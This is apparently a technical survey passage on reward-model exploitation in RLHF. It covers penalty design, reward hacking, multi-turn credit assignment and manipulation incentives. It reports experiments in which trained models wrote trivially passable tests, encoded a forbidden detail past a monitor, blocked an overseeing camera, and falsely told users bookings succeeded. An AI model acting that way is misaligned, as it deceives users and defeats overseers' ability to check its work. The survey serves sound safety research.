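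$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first term limits how much a policy can gain by moving a distance $K$, even when every reward is known. The second term limits how much can be learned from $M$ comparisons, which involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of them relevant. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model.

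They tested this with a 70B gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n achieved on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. A curve in $\log M$ fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Additional comparisons clearly bring rapidly diminishing returns, but the exact formula is less certain. If the peak is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take $1{,}000^4$, or a trillion, comparisons.

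These peaks are also optimistic, because Aouad and colleagues chose the best $n$ using the gold reward. A developer with only the proxy doesn't know where the peak is.

### Whether a KL penalty is enough

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one to PPO, the gold reward leveled off earlier, but at any given KL divergence it was no higher than without the penalty. The effect was much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty of the right strength can keep the gold reward from declining, but it doesn't help the model find better responses.

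Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model makes extreme errors often enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call a distribution of scores heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-ct}$ for every positive $c$.

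For example, suppose the reference model's responses score above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A new policy is the same, except that it scores above a million once in 100,000 responses instead of once in a trillion. Its average score rises by more than 10, but its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.00015 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, its average quality has hardly changed. With a high enough threshold in place of a million, such a policy can have as large an average score and as small a divergence as one likes. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

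Results are much better when quality and error are independent and both have light tails. If quality also has no upper limit, the average quality of the best penalized policy grows without bound as the penalty weakens. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice. The trick in the first table violates it because its large error always comes with low quality, so quality can fall there even without heavy tails.

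They also examined two existing reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model. An automatic search found strings with higher scores, but a policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the reference model. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the usual cause of exploitation today. A developer can also rule them out by limiting the range of the reward, as the regret bounds for rewards between 0 and 1 assume, but the reward model can still score responses incorrectly within that range.

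### Penalties that follow the error

A better penalty would reflect how wrong the reward model could be about the new policy's responses. Let $e$ be the reward model's error on a response and $w = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the response's importance weight. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w\,|e|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]} = \sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\varepsilon$$

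where $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses. The relevant measure of distance is thus the chi-squared divergence, which also determines how noisy importance weighting is. For best-of-n without ties, $1 + \chi^2 = n^2/(2n-1)$, or roughly $n/2$. Between $n = 64$ and $n = 10{,}000$, it rises from 32 to 5,000, while the KL divergence rises only from 3.2 to 8.2.

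Some of this risk is unavoidable. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that, in the worst case, any selection method falls short of a comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2}$, where $C^*$ is the average of $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over responses drawn from $\pi^*$. A reward model with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 can still be off by 0.5 on a response that the reference model writes once in 100 attempts. For a policy that always writes that response, $C^* = 100$ and the worst-case shortfall is at least 0.125.

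Best-of-n keeps selecting for the reward model's errors as $n$ grows, which causes an avoidable loss. Huang, Block and colleagues propose an alternative that accepts or rejects sampled responses to approximate the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems with checkable answers, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as $n$ increased, while the accuracy of the alternative did not fall.

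*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) builds the same idea into DPO. Its algorithm, χPO, replaces DPO's logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with the ratio plus its logarithm, which corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, a KL penalty alone allows a response to become up to about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as likely as under the reference model. The combined penalty limits the increase to roughly $1 + 1/\beta = 11$ times, apart from a constant factor. This is a form of pessimism, because a response that the reference model rarely writes needs a much higher score to become common.

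One example has four possible responses, two of them rare. With 100 comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The learner then cannot tell which of the two is good and may rate the bad one above the good one. The last two columns give the resulting policies at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Estimated reward | With KL penalty | With combined penalty |
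|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 93% |
| Common, bad | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 4% |
| Rare, good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Rare, bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 60% | 3% |
| Average true reward | 0.26 | | | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Even with the KL penalty, fine-tuning makes the model worse than the reference model. Doubling $\beta$ to 0.2 would raise its average reward to 0.42, so a penalty that is too weak causes much of the damage. The decent response also becomes less likely although the data support it, which gives another possible cause of likelihood displacement in DPO.

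Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that χPO's shortfall against any policy depends on how well the data cover that policy alone. Guarantees for DPO instead depend on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy the learner might choose. The researchers tested both algorithms on TL;DR summaries with a 1B Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates against a baseline.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
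|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is well within the noise. χPO degrades much less at bad settings, but its win rate still fell by more than eight points with extra training at $\beta = 0.05$.

### Correlated proxies

A reward model can be useful on ordinary responses and still mislead training. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy earns. This definition excludes both rewards that never measured quality and training that produces only mediocre improvements.

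If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, the definition leads to a guarantee:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

With a correlation of 0.6, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 3, the true reward rises by at least 0.19. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 10, the bound falls to −1.7 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

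In an RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a 70-million-parameter reward model was the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one supplied the "true" reward. The starting model had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference between the penalties was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so either can prevent a collapse if the developer finds the right strength. The researchers found the right strength using the true reward, which is normally unavailable.

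### Penalizing actions or visited states

The guarantee uses the divergence between the states and actions that two policies visit, whereas RLHF penalizes the divergence between their choices of action. In a bandit problem, the two divergences are equal. The probability of a prompt and response together is $\rho(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$, and since $\rho$ doesn't depend on the policy, it cancels in the ratio of the two policies' probabilities.

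In an MDP, the policy also influences which states come up. Suppose a policy can never return to a safe state after leaving it. The reference policy leaves with probability 1% at each step, and a new policy leaves with probability 2%. Within 50 steps, the new policy has a 64% chance of leaving, compared with 39% for the reference policy. But the KL divergence between their action choices averages only 0.0025 per step. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on this average can guarantee an improvement in true reward for every MDP.

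The same problem appeared in a simulation where a policy sets insulin doses for diabetes patients and the proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. Slightly lower doses barely changed the action distribution but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalties on visited states substantially improved the true reward over the reference policy's, but even the best penalties on actions did not improve it.

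Writing text one token at a time doesn't create this gap for a KL penalty. Adding a token has only one possible result, and only one path leads to each text, so the sum (not the average) of the KL penalties along the response equals the divergence between the distributions of visited texts. A gap requires random transitions, such as replies from users or tools, or several paths to the same state.

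Whether a chi-squared penalty is applied to each token or to the complete response matters even for ordinary text. KL penalties add up along a response, but chi-squared divergences compound, as they do in importance weights. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens with a divergence of 0.01 each, the token penalties add up to only 10, while the penalty for the whole response is about 21,000. Applying the penalty separately to each token would therefore remove most of its protection against rare, high-scoring responses.

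### Rewards for parts of a response as new targets

Rewards for individual steps can prevent exploits that a reward for the final outcome would allow. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, for instance, step labels exposed flaws in maths solutions that reached the right answer, which best-of-n selection could otherwise have exploited. But a model can also exploit the step rewards themselves. One trained by Clay and colleagues learned to collect partial credit without ever giving the right answer. They set up this failure deliberately, and both examples involve checkable answers, so neither shows how often step rewards prevent or create exploits in preference fine-tuning.

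Step rewards also strengthen selection for high scores. Suppose responses have 20 steps, all equally good, and each step's score has an independent normal error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the best of ten complete responses by total score yields a response whose score is too high by about 6.9 on average. Choosing the best of ten candidates at every step also requires generating 200 steps, but it raises the average error to about 30.8 and the KL bound from 1.4 to 28 nats. If the steps differed in quality, step rewards would also strengthen selection for real quality, so they are most useful when their errors are small.

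A developer can avoid adding new targets for exploitation by making the token rewards sum to the response's original score, as one version of RTO does. This leaves the best policy unchanged, but responses that exploit the original reward model still get the same total reward.

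## Conversations, tools and influence on later prompts

A language model can exploit a reward model with a single response to a prompt it did not influence. In conversations and when using tools, it can also influence its own later prompts, because its replies affect what the user writes next and its commands affect what a search engine or program returns. The contextual bandit description then no longer fits. The deterministic version of the token-level view doesn't fit either, because the user's or tool's response is uncertain.

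### A question with an uncertain reply

Suppose a user describes a problem vaguely. The model can answer at once, for a reward of 0.55, or ask a clarifying question. Half of all users supply the missing detail, for a reward of 1, and the other half give up, for a reward of 0. The average reward for asking is therefore 0.5, slightly less than for answering. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model does each half the time, the best policy asks 48.8% of the time.

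Now suppose a developer treats the whole conversation, including the user's reply, as one response written by the model. The formula for deterministic text then values asking at

$$\beta \log\!\left(\tfrac12 e^{1/\beta} + \tfrac12 e^{0/\beta}\right) = \log\frac{e+1}{2} \approx 0.62$$

This reverses the choice, and the resulting policy asks 51.8% of the time. As with the risky action in Levine's analysis, the formula assumes that the model can influence the odds. Here it assumes that the model can raise the probability of the helpful reply from 50% to 73%, with a KL penalty of 0.11. The error grows as the penalty gets weaker. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives asking a value of 0.93, and the policy asks 98% of the time instead of 38%.

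Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, show what this does to the token-level reading of DPO. With deterministic text, the scaled log ratios of the tokens add up to the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. With random replies, further value terms remain. Rearranged, their result is

$$\sum_t r_t = \beta \sum_t \log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]\Big)$$

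The last sum represents luck, meaning how much better or worse the replies were than expected. In the example, it is +0.5 if the user supplies the detail and −0.5 if the user gives up. DPO's loss has no term for luck, so the whole difference between two compared conversations is attributed to the model's choices. Training on many comparisons reduces this error but may not remove it, because the Bradley–Terry curve is not a straight line.

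One part of the token-level reading still holds. The scaled log ratio equals the advantage $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, because $Q^*$ already averages over the possible replies. The advantage of asking is about −0.025 whatever the user replies.

Oh and colleagues call this quantity the "progress advantage". They compute it by comparing a released model with its base version, and use it to score an agent's finished attempts. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight attempts raised the average success rate on four agent benchmarks from 33.1% to 38.8% for Gemma4-4B and from 54.7% to 62.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. The theory assumes that the released model is optimal for its training objective, an assumption that outsiders can't check.

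They also trained a small model on two puzzle games, so that they knew the true reference model, and used the score to choose among 128 attempts. In Sokoban, where every move works as intended, the score picked out a successful attempt for every starting position. In FrozenLake, where moves work as intended only 80% of the time, it beat random selection but was far from perfect. An advantage measures the quality of choices and excludes luck, so it can't identify an attempt that succeeded because of a lucky slip.

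### Assigning credit across turns

The simplest way to train on conversations is to treat each reply as a separate bandit problem, with the conversation so far as the prompt. But a rater who sees a clarifying question and not what follows can't tell whether it will help. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses this example to argue for comparing complete conversations. In its method, each reply is one action, and the value function makes one prediction per reply instead of one per token.

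The tests used simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, and the language model Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences and judged the results. With ordinary RLHF, learning from whole conversations beat learning from ratings of single replies in 54.8% of comparisons for a 770M model and 82% for a 3B model. A second algorithm, which looks for a policy that no other policy would beat on average, won 71.2% and 86.1% of comparisons against whole-conversation RLHF. Both methods divide up the conversation in the same way, so this further gain comes from the different objective.

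Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, avoid the value function. Their algorithm, REFUEL, works as follows:

1. The current model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. The model writes two alternative replies, and the conversation continues from each of them to the end.
3. A reward model scores both complete conversations, giving $R$ and $R'$.
4. Training adjusts the model to reduce

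$$\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y' \mid s)}\right] - (R - R')\right)^2$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies, $s$ is the conversation before them, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model before the update. If one reply asks the clarifying question and the other answers at once, $R - R'$ is 0.45 or −0.55 with equal probability. The best least-squares prediction of a random quantity is its mean, which is −0.05 in this case, so REFUEL gets the comparison right without modeling the user.

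Gao, Zhan and colleagues trained an 8B Llama 3 model on conversations of up to five turns, with a 70B model simulating the user. They compared REFUEL with variants of REBEL, a single-turn method with the same kind of loss. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model to the original, averaged over five turns.

| Earlier turns in training come from | Training adjusts only the last reply | Training adjusts replies at any turn |
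|---|---|---|
| A fixed dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| The model's own conversations | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Both changes seem to help by two or three points, but the individual gaps are uncertain because, with 500 evaluation prompts, the win rate at a single turn has a standard error of about two points. REFUEL's advantage appeared late in the conversation. At the fifth turn, its win rate was 58.6%, compared with 55.4% for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, although the larger model was ahead over all five turns, at 61.2%.

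In a second test, the user asked a preset list of questions. REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons on the same dataset, and the best alternative won 73.4%. The model could not influence the user's questions, so this gain must come from how its earlier replies affected its later ones.

Both methods give a conversation a single reward, as a bandit does for a response, but treat each reply as a separate action. A developer can therefore choose where an action ends separately from where a reward arrives. The developer can also divide replies into tokens, but discounting those tokens would change the problem, as it does for a single response. For this reason, Wen, Wan and colleagues discount between actions but not within them in *Reinforcing LLM Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*.

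A developer also has to decide whether the reward at the end of a conversation should train every reply or only the last one, and this choice matters for safety.

### The incentive argument

Carrying rewards back lets a model learn to ask useful questions. It also reinforces any reply that makes the user easier to please later, including a manipulative one. Training on one response at a time seems to rule this out, by the following argument:

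1. The reward for a response depends only on that response and its prompt.
2. The response has no effect on which prompts come up later in training.
3. These rewards alone determine how training changes the model.
4. A response therefore gains nothing by making later prompts easier, so training provides no incentive to do so.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove a version of it in *MONA* for agents that take several steps. An agent trained only on the reward for its current step has an incentive to control its current state and reward, but not later ones. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control the later ones too.

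The argument covers only incentives, so a model may still influence users by accident or because of habits it acquired in pretraining. Having no incentive to change people's preferences also does not give a model an incentive to avoid changing them.

The argument covers only what happens after a response ends, so it offers less protection when responses are long. If an agent works for hours with tools before anyone scores the result, the whole session may count as one response. In that case, the agent still has an incentive to use early steps to make later ones easier, for example by weakening the tests that will check its work, even if all the premises hold.

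A model trained on single responses can learn to ask a clarifying question if raters reward the question because they expect it to help. The reward still depends only on the prompt and the response, so the argument holds, but the model now takes future consequences into account as far as its raters can foresee them. It also has an incentive to make raters expect good consequences, whether or not they will follow.

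The second premise fails if developers repeatedly retrain a model on users' reactions. Besides the feedback loops that affect logged data, the model's earlier replies may have changed what those users ask and how they rate. A set of small experiments shows that training can favor models that changed their users, even though no single rating rewards a model for doing so.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if the environment contains it but the learner behaves as if it did not exist. In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs 0.5 now and adds 1 to the next reward:

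| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Always cooperating earns 0 per round and always defecting earns −0.5, but in any single round defecting gives the higher immediate reward. A learner trained only on immediate rewards should therefore defect, and REINFORCE almost always did.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many learners then cooperated, especially in large populations. They did so even when replacement happened after every step and was based only on the latest reward. A learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated before, so it tends to have a higher reward and be copied. This selection process breaks the third premise, because the outcome no longer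 depends only on each learner's own reward for its current action.

Even without an outer selection process, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although it gave future rewards no weight. The learner usually repeated its last action, so its estimate for each action came mostly from rounds in which it had also taken that action the time before. It therefore counted the effects of the previous action as effects of the current one. Drawing each training prompt independently, as the second premise requires, would prevent this.

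Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increases interest in similar ones. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. They tried rotating the learners through different copies of the environment, so that any later benefit from one learner's actions would go to another. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the recommender.

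These learners are far simpler than language models, but developers could select chatbots in the same way. A company that kept whichever chatbot version retained the most users after a month would be selecting for influence over users, even if it had trained every version on single responses.

### Manipulation within one or two replies

A model can do harm without influencing any later prompt. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations of only one or two turns. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful plans when users wanted encouragement. It also learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had returned an error they could not see.

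In one experiment, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. One would expect this from a contextual bandit whose context includes a description of the user. The incentive argument offers no protection here, because the reward for the current reply already favors the harmful behavior.

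Two countermeasures had limited success. Mixing in safety data improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when that data made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model began talking users out of booking instead.

The simulated users gave ratings according to instructions, so the experiments don't show how often real people would reward such replies. They also provide little evidence about longer conversations. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but that training was unstable, so the optimizer may have been too weak.

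### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, tries to keep the protection of short-sighted training without giving up useful plans. It trains each step to maximize

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. No reward from later steps carries back. In the clarifying-question example, an overseer who expects asking to be worth 0.5 can give it that much approval at once, before the user replies.

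Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments that they designed to make cheating pay:

- **Programming:** a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes tests for a problem and then a solution. It earns a reward for valid, correct tests and another for passing them. Ordinary training carried the second reward back to the first step, and the model learned to write tests that were trivially easy to pass.
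- **Loan decisions:** the same kind of model rewrites an application to remove a detail it must not use, then decides from the rewritten text alone. Ordinary training taught it to convey the forbidden detail through the tone of the rewrite, which a monitor failed to notice.
- **Camera Dropbox:** an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. By blocking the camera, the agent can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice.

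MONA prevented the cheating in all three experiments. The language-model experiments are the most informative because both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training used the second step's reward to train the first step. In the programming task, MONA's measured reward was lower than ordinary training's, but its solutions did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports results from the original team's released data. An ordinary PPO agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, these figures were 0% and 99.9%.

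That result relied on perfect approval, calculated from a policy that already behaved well. Heath replaced it with approval from a trained classifier. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so this is weak evidence of how well learned approval could eventually work.

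How the overseer forms the approval matters a great deal. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and using the outcome as approval for the first step. The cheating returned, because the frozen copy also responded to the tone of the rewrite. REFUEL also bases credit on outcomes, by completing the conversation from each reply. This kind of credit is useful for learning to plan because it is accurate, but for the same reason it also rewards plans that no overseer would have approved.

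MONA's drawback is that the agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. If asking a question were really worth 0.9 but the overseer thought it was worth 0.4, MONA would teach the model to answer at once, which is worth 0.55. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most cheating.

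A developer can compromise by letting rewards reinforce actions taken a few steps earlier. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera but helped it complete the task when approval was noisy. Even with very noisy approval, at least one horizon gave good performance without cheating. MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as a flattering reply or a program that contains the expected test answers. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge.

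### Influence without an incentive

Short-sighted training can also change people, even when it gives the system no incentive to do so. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect the recommender to offer. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed most users towards tastes that made them more predictable, and so easier to engage. One trained only on immediate engagement pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

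Carroll and colleagues gave the recommendations three scores, based on users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained recommenders to do well on all three scores at once, which penalizes large shifts in taste.

| Training | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
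| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term training scored best when judged by users' current tastes and worst on the other two measures, so users ended up engaged with things they would not originally have wanted. With the penalty, however, it scored better on those two measures than either short-term version. Planning ahead can also help a recommender avoid changing users' tastes, but this requires an accurate model of how those tastes change, which was easier to obtain in the simulation than it would be for real users. The simulation also gave the long-term recommender a clear incentive to shift tastes, and Carroll and colleagues note that not every real system will do so.
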